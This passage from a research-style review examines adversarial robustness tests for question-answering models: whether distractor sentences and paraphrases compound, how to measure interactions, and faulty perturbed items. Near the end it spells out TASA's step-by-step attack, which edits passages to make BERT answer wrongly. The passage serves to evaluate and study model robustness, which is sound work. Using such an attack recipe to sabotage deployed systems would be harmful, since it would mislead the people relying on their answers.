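These faults could explain a good part of a measured drop in score. RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, scored 81.17 F1 on Maharana and Bansal's unaltered SQuAD 2.0 items and 50.71 when they applied AddSentDiverse and PerturbAnswer together, a drop of 30.5 points. In the worst case, if RoBERTa scored 0 on every faulty item and those items were originally of average difficulty, they account for 0.183 × 81.17 = 14.9 points, nearly half the drop. If it did as well on the faulty items as on the sound ones, removing them would leave the score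 at 50.71.

The table applies the worst case to each condition by dividing the measured score by the assumed share of sound items.

| Condition | Measured F1 | Assumed share of sound items | F1 on sound items if faulty ones score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.2 | 100% | 81.2 |
| AddSentDiverse | 65.5 | 95% | 68.9 |
| PerturbAnswer | 72.0 | 86% | 83.7 |
| Both | 50.7 | 82% | 62.1 |

Under these assumptions, faulty paraphrases could explain the whole drop from using PerturbAnswer alone. They would explain an even larger drop, so RoBERTa probably got some of the faulty items right. Adding the paraphrase to the distractor lowers the measured score by 14.8 points, but perhaps by only 7 on sound items. Some extra difficulty remains, though how much depends heavily on the assumed 86%.

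If the faults are not independent but their rates stay the same, the share of sound items hardly changes. It ranges from 81% (100 − 14 − 5), when no item has both faults, to 86%, when every item with a bad distractor also has a bad paraphrase.

A more serious problem is that two changes can each be harmless alone but spoil the item together. The distractor about NBC and foreign distribution, from the earlier example, is harmless as long as the question specifies ABC and domestic television distribution. A paraphrase might shorten the question to "Which division handles television distribution?", which is also harmless if the original passage mentions only one such division. With both changes, the passage contains two answers that fit the question. Checking each method separately can't reveal this kind of fault, which could bring the share of sound items below 81%.

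There is some evidence that a change does more damage to text that has already been altered. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, changed a few words in sentences from film reviews and then swapped one more word for a supposed synonym. People judged that the swap kept the sentiment in 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of the altered ones. In one altered sentence, the swap replaced "bad" with "unhealthy" in the phrase "a bad high school production of musicals".

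If PerturbAnswer's 86% fell by the same proportion, it would be about 72%, and only 68% of combined items would be sound. Faulty items could then account for up to about 26 of the 30.5 points. This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues chose altered sentences in which the swap had changed a classifier's prediction, which favours bad swaps. Also, adding a distractor doesn't change the sentence that PerturbAnswer rewords.

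### Filters, judges and gates

Checking thousands of items by hand is expensive, so researchers use programs to filter out bad ones. Cao and colleagues use an answerability classifier, a version of RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 to detect when a passage doesn't answer a question. It correctly identified 81.8% of the unanswerable questions in that dataset. It caught over 98% in their other four datasets, but the unanswerable questions there came from unrelated passages and were easy to spot. The classifier also can't detect whether the answer to an answerable question has changed. Cao and colleagues apply it after rewording the answer sentence but before adding the distractor, reasoning that the distractor can't affect the correct answer. It would therefore miss any fault that the two changes cause together.

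They also require each reworded sentence $s'$ to be similar to the original $s$ and reasonably fluent:

$$\operatorname{sim}(s',s) - \frac{\operatorname{PPL}(s')}{\operatorname{PPL}(s)} \ge -2.$$

PPL is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. The threshold is lenient enough that a sentence with a similarity of 0 would pass if its perplexity was no more than double the original's. This may be why "sports channels" became "gambols epithelial ducts" in one passage about television. That phrase was outside the sentence containing the answer, so the item kept its correct answer.

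Another option is to have a language model judge whether the meaning has changed. Zhu and colleagues found by manual inspection that GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro often accepted rewritten maths problems whose meaning had changed. GPT-4-Turbo was a better judge, but it still missed subtle changes when a weaker model had done the rewriting. Current models are much stronger, but their judgments still have to be compared with people's to measure how reliable they are.

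Golsefid (August 2026) combines several such checks in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. The study altered 100 school maths problems in seven ways, including paraphrasing them and adding irrelevant sentences. For each paraphrase, a program checked that the numbers were intact, a language model checked that the new text entailed the original, and a model judge checked that the meaning and answer were unchanged. Of 5,673 candidate alterations of all types, 4,473 (78.9%) passed every check required for their type.

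The entailment check tests only whether the new text entails the old one, so it can let through additions that change the answer. Suppose a problem asks how much money a farmer keeps from selling eggs, and the new version adds that she gives half of it to her sister. The new text still entails the old one and keeps all the original numbers, but the answer has halved. Only the model judge could catch this. Golsefid leaves comparing the checks with human judgements to future work, so the share of faulty items among the 4,473 is unknown. Each of those items also has only one type of change.

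A direct human check of combined items would need only a small sample. If about 82% of the items are sound, a random sample of roughly 230 would estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. The annotators should answer the questions without seeing the reference answers, and a comparable group should answer the unaltered versions to show how many errors are ordinary slips.

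## How can one tell whether two perturbations compound?

Maharana and Bansal write of the "compounding effect" of mixing distractors with paraphrases, and report that the combination always lowers scores further. "Compounding" can mean at least three things:

- The score on combined items is lower than the score under the more harmful of the two changes.
- The drop on combined items is larger than the two separate drops added together.
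- Some items that survive each change alone fail when both are present.

Maharana and Bansal's statement makes only the first of these claims, the weakest. If a distractor makes a model miss some questions and a paraphrase makes it miss a few others, applying both should make it miss all of them, even if the two changes don't affect each other. The claim could still be false, because a paraphrase can also make a distractor less misleading, as it did in the Normandy item. But even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the changes reinforce each other.

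### Four conditions and two expectations

Testing whether a distractor and a paraphrase reinforce each other takes four conditions: the unaltered items, the items with a distractor, the items with a paraphrase, and the items with both. This is a full factorial design, which includes every combination of the changes under study. The number of conditions grows quickly as factors or levels are added. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a design with three factors at three levels each, which needs 27 conditions.

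Let $S_0$ be the score on unaltered items, $S_D$ the score with the distractor, $S_P$ the score with the paraphrase and $S_{DP}$ the score with both. The interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops:

$$I = (S_0 - S_{DP}) - \big[(S_0 - S_D) + (S_0 - S_P)\big] = (S_P - S_{DP}) - (S_0 - S_D).$$

The right-hand form is often easier to think about. It is the damage that the distractor does to paraphrased items, minus the damage it does to the originals. A positive value means that the pair does more harm than the separate drops predict. (Some studies subtract the other way round. In *Compound Prompt Constraints* and in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), a negative value means extra harm.)

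If the interaction is zero, the score under both changes is the additive expectation, $S_D + S_P - S_0$. The alternative is a multiplicative expectation:

$$E_{\text{mult}} = \frac{S_D \times S_P}{S_0}.$$

If the distractor and the paraphrase act independently, the expected score under both is the original score multiplied by the share of correct answers that remains under each one alone. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) takes this expectation from a 1939 paper on jointly applied poisons and divides the observed score by it. A ratio below 1 means the combination does more harm than independent effects would.

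When both changes do harm, the multiplicative expectation exceeds the additive one by the product of the two drops divided by $S_0$. A score between the two is therefore better than the additive expectation but worse than the multiplicative one. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) uses simulated data in which two causes multiply to demonstrate the general problem. A regression on the raw outcome finds an interaction, but a regression on its logarithm finds none, because logarithms turn products into sums. A claim that two changes interact is therefore incomplete without the expectation the researcher used.

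### A hundred questions

Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. With the distractor alone, it misses 16 of those 80, which leaves 64 correct. With the paraphrase alone, it misses 10, which leaves 70. Four questions are missed in both cases, so the system misses 16 + 10 − 4 = 22 questions under at least one of the changes and answers the other 58 correctly under each change separately.

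If a model facing both perturbations together fails exactly the questions it fails under at least one of them alone, the expected score depends entirely on how much the two sets of failures overlap.

| Assumed overlap | Questions broken by each change alone | Expected score under both |
|---|---|---|
| Every question the paraphrase breaks also breaks under the distractor | 10 | 64 |
| The overlap found by matching questions | 4 | 58 |
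| Independent failures (multiplicative) | 2 | 56 |
| No shared failures (additive) | 0 | 54 |

A score of 58 with both changes would be lower than the 64 or 70 with either change alone, even though combining them would have caused no new failures.

Now suppose the system scores 50 with both changes applied. The joint drop is 30 and the separate drops add up to 26, so the interaction is +4. The ratio to the multiplicative expectation is 50/56, or 0.89. The system answered the same 58 questions correctly under each change alone, so it must have missed at least 8 of them under both changes. It may have missed more, because some of its 50 correct answers may be to questions it missed under a single change. If there were three of these, there were 11 new failures.

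The interaction of +4 understates the 8 new failures because the four shared failures count in both separate drops but only once in the joint drop. If the pair repairs nothing, the interaction equals the new failures minus the shared ones. A system could therefore have a zero or negative interaction and still fail, under the combined changes, on many questions that it could handle under each change alone. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025), 85% of the combined interventions in a test of medical language models did less harm than the sum of their parts, but some of these may still have caused new failures.

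Counting items this way requires a score that marks each answer right or wrong, such as exact match. With F1, an answer can get half credit, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off for failure. Someone also needs to read the new failures, because the two changes together might give a question a second correct answer, and a model that gave that answer would be counted as failing.

### New failures behind a steady average

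Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, counted both new failures and repairs in a test of robot-control models. They changed six things about 400 simulated task set-ups, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction, first one at a time and then all together. Under moderate changes, one model, OpenVLA-OFT, failed the joint test on 54 set-ups that it had passed under each change alone, and passed it on 55 that it had failed under at least one change alone. The net difference was one set-up in 400, although 109 outcomes had changed.

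Some of these reversals could be due to chance, since several of the models act partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara reran the whole test for three such models. The rate of new failures moved by at most 2.25 percentage points and the rate of repairs by at most 2.75, so both were fairly stable. The net difference was less stable, and for one model it shrank from 7 points to 3.

Luo and colleagues found something similar with language models. Five models played a doctor questioning a simulated patient, who could withhold facts, invent symptoms or be difficult in other ways. When a pair of behaviours included inventing symptoms, the ratio to the multiplicative expectation was 0.70 to 0.81. Under these pairs, the models failed on 35 to 44% of the cases they had diagnosed correctly both with a cooperative patient and under each behaviour alone. For pairs without invented symptoms, the ratio was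 close to 1 (0.97 to 1.09), but the models still failed on 11 to 16% of such cases.

Part of that 11 to 16% is probably chance. If a model gets each question right nine times in ten whatever the wording, a tenth of the questions that pass the first three conditions will fail the fourth by chance. Rerunning the unaltered questions shows how large this rate is.

One case is easier to explain as reinforcement. The patient has vertigo set off by moving the head. All five models diagnosed it when the patient only exaggerated and contradicted himself, and also when he only withheld facts. When he did both, four of the five diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. The exaggerated duration pointed to the wrong illness, and the patient no longer volunteered the true duration that would have corrected it. The word-matching system in the toy example about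 precipitation showed the same pattern, failing only when both changes were present.

### Comparisons that mislead

Extra harm is hard to detect when scores are near the floor. If a system falls from 80 to 20 under the distractor and to 40 under the paraphrase, the additive expectation is −20. Every possible score is higher than that, so the interaction must be negative. In Sawada and Kasahara's test, a small model called PredVLA succeeded on at most 1.2% of set-ups with all the changes present, but reworded instructions alone had already brought it close to zero, so the lack of extra harm from the other changes is not evidence that it could cope with them. The floor is higher on multiple-choice tests, since guessing among four options gives an average score of 25%.

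Another mistake is to compare the joint drop with the average of the separate drops rather than their sum. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) gave thirteen language models school maths problems with an odd instruction added, with harmless background details added, or with both. The average drops were 8.52, 7.01 and 12.91 points. They correctly describe the joint drop as 66% worse than the average of the other two, but the joint drop from two additive changes would be 100% worse than that average. The separate drops add up to 15.53 points, so the two changes together did less harm than they would have if their effects were additive.

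Chatziveroglou and colleagues also drew a new random sample of 56 problems for each experiment. For seven of the thirteen models, the two perturbations together did less damage than one of them alone. The details may have made the odd instruction easier to ignore, or those models may have been given easier problems in the combined test.

Using the same questions in every condition removes this doubt and makes the estimate of the interaction much more precise. In the 100-question example, the interaction would have a standard error of about 9 points if it were computed from four separate samples, but about 3.4 if every condition used the same questions and there were no repairs. Even then, +4 could easily be chance, and an interaction of that size would need about 1,000 questions to be convincing.

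Choosing the worst of many variants exaggerates harm too. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) groups changes to a prompt by type and reports the largest drop within each group. That is a reasonable measure of the worst case, but a group with more variants has more chances to produce a bad result. The effect is stronger when a test picks the worst variant separately for each question, as AddSent does. Suppose a system fails any given version of a question 5% of the time, purely by chance. With five distractors, 23% of questions will have at least one failure. If the combined condition pairs each distractor with five paraphrases, there are 25 versions, and 72% of questions will have at least one failure. The combination would seem to do far more harm than distractors alone, even if neither change had any effect. A fair comparison gives every condition the same number of attempts,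 or fixes one distractor and one paraphrase per question in advance.

### Learner English with typing errors

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the four-condition design on large language models in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*. They tested neither distractors nor standard paraphrases, so their study is useful here as an example of the method, not as evidence about items that combine the two.

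The four conditions are standard English, learner English, standard English with typing errors, and learner English with typing errors. To produce the learner English, a program rewrote each prompt with the grammar and vocabulary of a beginner whose first language is Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian or Spanish. A second program added typing errors at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping characters, taking into account which keys are neighbours. The models were ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

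Three of the six tasks have fixed answers: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school maths) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text). The table compares MMLU accuracy at the highest error rate, averaged over the eight first languages, with the two expectations.

| Model | Standard English | Learner English | Typing errors | Both | Additive expectation | Multiplicative expectation |
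|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 70.4 | 80.8 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 62.7 | 60.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 50.9 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 42.2 | 29.5 | 35.1 |

Combining the two changes lowers every model's score more than either change alone, but no model's drop exceeds the sum of the two separate drops. Three of the models score within about half a point of the score expected if the two effects multiply, as they would if the changes acted independently.

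LLaMA is the exception. Liu and colleagues attribute its result to saturation, meaning that once one change has lowered the score, the other has little left to damage. But typing errors still cost LLaMA 6.3 points on learner English, slightly more than they cost the other models. What stands out is the 19.1 points they cost it on standard English, where the others lost 5 to 7. Its negative interaction comes from that unusually large single drop. (Liu and colleagues also report a strongly sub-additive result for ChatGPT-5.2 on MMLU, about 11 points on average, but the scores they print give an average interaction of almost exactly zero.)

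On GSM8K, the average interaction between the two perturbations was close to zero, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points across conditions. On HellaSwag, combining them hurt performance slightly less than the sum of their separate effects for all four models.

The other three tasks have open-ended answers. GPT-4o graded conversations in MT-Bench and compared replies with a reference answer in AlpacaFarm. For IFEval, a program checked whether replies followed explicit instructions. The next table gives the average interactions, with Liu and colleagues' signs reversed so that a positive number means extra harm.

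| Task | ChatGPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (grade) | +0.21 | +0.15 | −0.12 | +0.03 |
| IFEval (points) | −8.4 | +6.3 | −9.8 | −0.4 |
| AlpacaFarm (points) | +5.1 | +0.8 | +2.4 | +1.1 |

ChatGPT-5.2's results on AlpacaFarm show why the fourth condition is worth running. Even the heaviest typing errors lower its score by less than 1 point on standard English, so they would have seemed almost harmless if tested separately. On learner English, typing errors lower the score by about 5 points more than they do on standard English. On IFEval, the same model's interaction has the opposite sign, so a result from one task is a poor guide to another.

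Liu and colleagues compare average scores, so their results don't show how many questions the models answered correctly under each change alone but incorrectly under both. The typing errors also differ between conditions, because the program applies them to texts with different wording. Learner English lowered all four models' MMLU scores by 13 to 21 points, a large drop for a rewriting that should keep the meaning, so some of the rewritten questions may have lost information needed to answer them.

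## Is the combination harder for models trained on reading comprehension?

Maharana and Bansal published all the scores needed to calculate an interaction, but didn't calculate one. They tested RoBERTa-base, the smaller of RoBERTa's two standard versions. One copy was trained on SQuAD 2.0 and another on NewsQA, a collection of questions about CNN news articles. Neither was trained on altered items. The people who wrote NewsQA's questions saw only an article's headline and summary, so they had less chance to copy the wording of the article's text.

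The main results table has scores for two pairings. The first adds one distractor (AddSentDiverse) and puts near-synonyms in the answer sentence (PerturbAnswer). The second adds two distractors (AddKSentDiverse) and rewords the question (PerturbQuestion). Maharana and Bansal also tested the SQuAD-trained copy on the first pairing with NewsQA articles, a kind of text it had never trained on.

The first four columns of figures below are F1 scores from the paper. The last three aren't in the paper, but were calculated from those scores with the formulas for the two expectations and the interaction. A positive interaction means that the combination does extra harm.

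| Test | Unaltered | Distractor | Paraphrase | Both | Additive expectation | Multiplicative expectation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, first pairing | 81.17 | 65.50 | 71.97 | 50.71 | 56.30 | 58.08 | +5.59 |
| SQuAD, second pairing | 81.17 | 45.31 | 43.67 | 31.56 | 7.81 | 24.38 | −23.75 |
| NewsQA, first pairing | 58.40 | 51.47 | 59.08 | 51.43 | 52.15 | 52.07 | +0.72 |
| NewsQA, second pairing | 58.40 | 48.31 | 36.76 | 29.56 | 26.67 | 30.41 | −2.89 |
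| Trained on SQuAD, tested on NewsQA, first pairing | 48.36 | 42.39 | 39.95 | 35.08 | 33.98 | 35.02 | −1.10 |

The combined score is the lowest in every row, but only the first row shows much more harm than the separate drops predict.

### One distractor and a reworded answer sentence

On SQuAD, a single distractor lowers RoBERTa's score by 15.67 points when the answer sentence has its original wording and by 21.26 points when it has synonyms. These drops are 19% and 30% of the respective scores without the distractor. The combined score is therefore lower than expected, whether the distractor is assumed to remove the same number of points in both cases or the same share of the score.

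Chance is unlikely to explain the 5.6-point interaction. By the calculation used in the 100-question example, an interaction of that size is about twice its standard error with roughly 150 questions if every condition uses the same questions, or roughly 1,000 if each condition has its own sample. Maharana and Bansal took their test questions from part of SQuAD 2.0's 11,873-question development set.

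The average also implies some new failures. If all four conditions used the same questions, F1 is close to a right-or-wrong score, and no alteration fixed an answer RoBERTa had originally gotten wrong, then at least 5.6 questions in every 100 were answered correctly under each change alone but incorrectly under both together. The true number could be much higher if many of the same questions failed under each change alone.

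Spoiled items are a more serious worry, but they can't easily explain this result. If the distractor and the paraphrase spoil items independently, and RoBERTa scores 0 on every spoiled item, the spoiling lowers the combined score and the multiplicative expectation by the same proportion, so their ratio stays at 0.87. For spoiling alone to explain that ratio, the two changes together would have to spoil about 13% of the items that neither spoils by itself. Nobody has checked the combined items for such faults, so this remains possible, though 13% seems high for a distractor that is usually about a different person or place.

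### Two distractors and a reworded question

The second pairing produces SQuAD's lowest score and its largest negative interaction. The separate drops are 35.86 and 37.50 points, from an original score of about 81. If the drops simply added, the score would be only 7.81, leaving almost no room for the pair to lower it further.

The multiplicative expectation is less vulnerable to this problem, and RoBERTa also scored about 7 points above it. Adding two distractors cut RoBERTa's score by 44% on the original questions but by only 28% on the reworded ones. So the questions that RoBERTa could still answer after rewording were more resistant to distractors than the average question.

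Shared failures could account for all of this. If RoBERTa missed about 24 of every 100 questions both with the distractors alone and with the rewording alone, it would score 31.56 on the combined items without any new failures. Some questions may be so fragile that almost any change makes the model miss them. RoBERTa may also have given no answer to some questions after the rewording garbled them, and adding a distractor cannot lower its score on those questions.

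PerturbQuestion alone lowered RoBERTa's score by 37.5 points, a suspiciously large drop. BERT, generally the weaker model, lost only about 3 points on Gan and Ng's light rewordings, which two people had approved, and *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) reports a similar fall for BERT on such questions, from 88.0 to 85.3. New syntax may be harder than new vocabulary, but outputs like "Where does Normany exist?" suggest that part of RoBERTa's drop comes from garbled questions. The human check of 16 items per method was too small to show how much.

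It would be tempting to conclude that rewording the passage compounds with distractors while rewording the question doesn't. But the second pairing changes the paraphrase method and the number of distractors at once. Separating them would take two further scores: one distractor with PerturbQuestion, and two distractors with PerturbAnswer. The main table has neither. (The pairings also affect shared words differently, which is another possible reason for the opposite signs.)

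### NewsQA

The first pairing's extra harm nearly disappears on NewsQA. PerturbAnswer alone raises the NewsQA-trained model's score by 0.68 points, but adding it to a distractor lowers the score by 0.04 points, from 51.47 to 51.43. The resulting interaction of +0.72 points is too small to distinguish confidently from zero, even with several thousand questions.

NewsQA's longer passages may be part of the reason. Cao and colleagues suggest that a few changed words or one added sentence matter less in a long text, and their TASA attack lowered BERT's F1 by 12.1 points on NewsQA and 37.4 on SQuAD. But length can't explain why PerturbAnswer lowered the SQuAD-trained model's score on NewsQA by 8.41 points but didn't hurt the NewsQA-trained model. Both models could receive the same altered articles, so the difference probably comes from what each learned from its training data.

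This contrast also limits how much of the SQuAD-trained model's loss one can blame on spoiled paraphrases. If PerturbAnswer had left many NewsQA articles without a recognizable answer, the NewsQA-trained model should have lost points too. (It could have kept returning the recorded answer after a bad synonym changed the sentence's meaning, so its steady score doesn't show that every paraphrase was accurate.)

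On news articles, the SQuAD-trained model's combined score is 35.08, almost exactly the 35.02 expected if the two effects multiply. The distractor removes 12% of its score whether or not the answer sentence is reworded. Since the combination does extra harm to this model only on SQuAD articles, the first row of the table can't describe how this copy of RoBERTa handles the two changes in general.

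The second pairing gives a less unusual result on NewsQA than on SQuAD. Its combined score on NewsQA falls between the two expected scores, slightly below the one that assumes independent effects. PerturbQuestion causes most of the drop, lowering the score by 21.64 points alone and by 18.75 points when the two distractors are already present.

### A paraphrase or another distractor?

A combined item contains more alterations than an item with one distractor, so it might be harder for that reason alone. Maharana and Bansal's results allow a partial check. On SQuAD, F1 falls from 65.50 with one distractor to 45.31 with two and 43.49 with three.

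| Already present | Added change | Further drop on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| One distractor | a second distractor | 20.19 |
| One distractor | synonyms in the answer sentence | 14.79 |
| Two distractors | a third distractor | 1.82 |
| Two distractors | a reworded question | 13.75 |

Adding a second distractor lowers scores more than paraphrasing the answer sentence does. Once there are two distractors, a third has little effect, but rewording the question still lowers scores by nearly 14 points. Rewording evidently causes errors on some questions that more distractors would not, either because the new wording is hard to understand or because it damaged the question.

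If each distractor lowered RoBERTa's score by 15.67 points, the model would score 49.83 with two, but it scored 45.31. This interaction of about +4.5 between two distractors is nearly as large as the +5.59 between a distractor and a paraphrase, so extra harm of this size need not come from mixing the two types.

The sequence of drops is odd. A second distractor made from the same question should often fool the model on questions it already gets wrong because of the first, so the second drop should be smaller than the first. Instead it was larger, and the third was almost zero. Random insertion positions and random fake answers add some noise, but probably not enough to produce this pattern over thousands of items. Different conditions may have included different questions.

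### "Always leads to a larger drop"

Maharana and Bansal write that combining a distractor with a paraphrase "always leads to a larger drop". If they mean a larger drop than either change causes alone, every row of the first table is consistent with the claim, but the margin in the third row is only 0.04 points, which is no evidence of a real difference. The main table gives scores for only two of the six combined versions listed in their appendix, so it doesn't support "always" for the other four.

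The combined drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops only in the two rows with positive interactions, and in one of them the excess is less than a point. The paper gives only averages, so readers can't count the new failures.

The paper gives the size of the drops as 4 to 45%, which doesn't match every score in its main table. The changes there run from a gain of 0.68 points (PerturbAnswer on NewsQA) to a loss of 49.61 points (the second pairing on SQuAD). As percentages of the unaltered score, they run from a gain of 1% to a loss of 61%. Leaving out the combined items doesn't remove the mismatch, since the gain on NewsQA is still outside the range.

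### Which questions are in each average?

Maharana and Bansal don't report how many items each attack produced. This matters because an attack can't alter every question. PerturbAnswer, for example, needs a sentence containing the answer, but about half the questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set have no answer in the passage. The PerturbAnswer test must either include those questions unaltered or leave them out.

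The mix of questions may have changed in some of the tests. On the full development set, a system that always declined to answer would score about 50, because half the questions are unanswerable. RoBERTa scored 43.67 under PerturbQuestion and 31.56 under the second pairing. Either those tests contained a smaller share of unanswerable questions, or RoBERTa answered many questions that it should have declined.

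If the mix of questions did change, the unaltered score of 81.17 is the wrong baseline. The first pairing's interaction would be zero if RoBERTa scored 86.8 on the unaltered versions of the questions that the attacks could change. The multiplicative comparison is less sensitive to the baseline, which would have to reach 93.0 before the extra harm disappeared. If the alterable questions were already harder than average, the interaction would be larger than +5.59.

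### Other studies before 2023

Most other reading-comprehension studies of the period tested distractors and paraphrases separately. *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* uses Gan and Ng's reworded questions and AddSent as separate test sets, and *DuReader_robust* also has separate subsets. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) tried added sentences and paraphrases as separate attacks on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams in China. Paraphrase didn't work well as an attack, so the final benchmark leaves it out.

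*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) includes AddSentDiverse, PerturbAnswer and PerturbQuestion, so researchers had the tools to run the combined test. By default, though, the toolkit applies each change alone and compares the result with the original data.

TASA is the only other study found from before 2023 that scores a distractor, a paraphrase and both together. Cao and colleagues tested the attack against BERT on the first version of SQuAD, where every question has an answer, and switched off each half in turn. They also reported how many of the 10,570 questions each version of the attack altered.

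| Condition | Questions altered | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | none | 88.23 | 80.91 |
| Distractor only | 8,709 | 70.91 | 59.63 |
| Reworded answer sentence only | 5,646 | 67.68 | 54.13 |
| Both halves switched on | 9,559 | 50.87 | 40.06 |

Whether the effects of distractors and paraphrases seem additive or multiplicative depends on the metric. Taken at face value, BERT's F1 score of 50.87 is close to the additive expectation of 50.36. Its exact match score of 40.06 is well above the additive expectation of 32.85 and close to the multiplicative expectation of 39.89, which assumes the effects are independent.

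The item counts affect the result more, because each altered score is an average over only the questions that the attack could alter, and the rewording alone could alter barely half of them. Adding back the unaltered questions, and assuming that BERT scores its usual 88.23 on them, puts every condition on the same 10,570 questions. The F1 scores become 73.96 with the distractor, 77.25 with the rewording and 54.44 with both. If the two effects simply added, the combined score would be 62.98, so the interaction changes from −0.5 to +8.5.

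That assumption is rough, since the questions that TASA couldn't reword may be harder than average because many of them share no replaceable word with the answer sentence. Still, the calculation shows that differences in which questions an attack alters can be enough to create or hide an interaction larger than the one in Maharana and Bansal's first row.

TASA's positive figure may also arise because using both halves of the attack gives it more edits to try, which doesn't apply to their test. Cao and colleagues' attack tries several edits on BERT and keeps the most damaging.

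## What happens when the combined attack is fitted to one model?

Unlike Maharana and Bansal's methods, TASA (Twin Answer Sentences Attack) chooses its edits by testing them on one model, so it can produce different versions of the same passage for BERT and BiDAF. The "twins" are the reworded answer sentence and the distractor, both made from the original answer sentence.

### From one answer sentence to two

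Cao and colleagues deleted the words that the answer sentence shares with the question and found that BERT and BiDAF did much worse. They then designed TASA, an attack that targets those words in seven steps.

1. A program replaces pronouns with the names they refer to, so that later steps can change the names.
2. It finds the keywords. These are the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the answer sentence that also occur in the question, in any inflection, and lie outside the answer.
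3. It ranks the keywords by how much the model depends on each one.
4. Starting with the highest-ranked keyword, it tries synonyms from WordNet and a paraphrase database. After each word it keeps the five versions that hurt the model most.
5. It discards versions that fail the answerability and fluency filters.
6. It copies the original answer sentence to make a distractor. The keywords stay, but random names and nouns of the same type replace the other names and nouns, and then the answer. After each replacement it again keeps the five most damaging versions.
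7. It adds the most damaging distractor to the end of the matching reworded passage.

The ranking in step 3 uses the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. For a passage $c$, a question $q$ and a right answer $a$, the importance of keyword $x_i$ is

$$I_i = p(a \mid c, q) - p(a \mid c_{-i}, q),$$

where $c_{-i}$ is the passage with a blank marker in place of $x_i$. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90, and hiding one keyword cuts it to 0.55, that keyword has an importance of 0.35. Steps 4, 6 and 7 score an edit in the same way, with the edited passage in place of the masked one. The rewording stops early if all five surviving versions lower the probability by at least 0.2, and it never changes more than five words.

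Cao and colleagues call this a black-box attack because it doesn't use the model's internal parameters. It needs the model's probabilities, though, so it wouldn't work as described on a service that returns only text. The search scores edits only by the right answer's probability, so an edit scores equally well whether it makes the model favour the planted answer (the wrong one in the distractor) or some other wrong answer.

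### The Tesla passage

One published example comes from a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla. The question is "What did Tesla's father originally want him to do?" and the answer is "enter the priesthood". The sentence containing the answer says that Tesla's father promised to send him to engineering school, and adds in brackets that "his father had originally wanted him to enter the priesthood".

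TASA changes the keywords "father", "originally" and "wanted" to "dad", "in the beginning" and "required", so the bracketed text reads "his dad had in the beginning required him to enter the priesthood". "Required" is stronger than "wanted", but the answer is still correct.

The distractor repeats the original sentence with its keywords intact. "Tesla" becomes "The Bureau of Near Eastern Affairs", presumably because the program took Tesla for an organization, and "enter the priesthood" becomes "sadden the businessman". BERT answered the altered item with "sadden the businessman".

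The question's four content words are "Tesla", "father", "originally" and "want". The table shows how many of them each sentence contains, assuming both rows with a distractor use the same one.

| Version of the item | Shared with answer sentence | Shared with distractor | Overlap difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4 | no distractor | none |
| Distractor only | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Reworded only | 1 | no distractor | none |
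| Both | 1 | 3 | −2 |

A program that counted shared words would fail only on the last version, as in the toy example about precipitation, because TASA builds its distractor from the answer sentence. Barring a random word that happens to appear in the question, the distractor can share at most as many words with the question as the answer sentence does, until the rewording removes some of the answer sentence's overlap. AddSent's distractors can easily share more words with the question than the answer sentence does, since they are built from the question itself.

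Two other attacks on this passage failed to stop BERT from answering correctly. TextFooler changed "recovered from the illness" to "recaptured from the malady" but did not change the bracketed text about the priesthood. T3 added "Our our father our want father to us entering of ordained."

TASA also depends on how closely the question's wording matches the passage's. SQuAD's *Nikola Tesla* article has a second question about the same fact, "What was Tesla's father's original plans for Tesla?" Its only keyword is "father", because "original" and "originally" are separate dictionary words, so TASA would have one word to replace instead of three.

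The published outputs don't entirely match the description of the algorithm. In the Tesla passage, "Tesla returned to his birthtown" becomes "Tesla delivered to his birthtown", although "returned" is in neither the answer sentence nor the question. All four printed examples have changes like this. In one, about the opening of a football stadium, the answer sentence is unchanged and all the synonyms are in other sentences. The rewording half of TASA therefore probably does more than remove overlap from one sentence.

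### Three models and five datasets

Cao and colleagues attacked BERT, BiDAF and the large version of SpanBERT, a variant of BERT trained to predict whole spans of text. This version has 24 layers, compared with BERT's 12. They trained each model separately on SQuAD 1.1, NewsQA, Natural Questions (questions typed into Google), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one paragraph) and TriviaQA, then ran the attack from scratch on each of the fifteen resulting systems.

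The table gives F1 before and after the attack. Each "margin" column shows how many more points TASA lowered the score by than the stronger of TextFooler and T3 did. A negative margin means one of those two lowered the score more.

| Dataset | Average passage (tokens) | BERT | Margin | SpanBERT | Margin | BiDAF | Margin |
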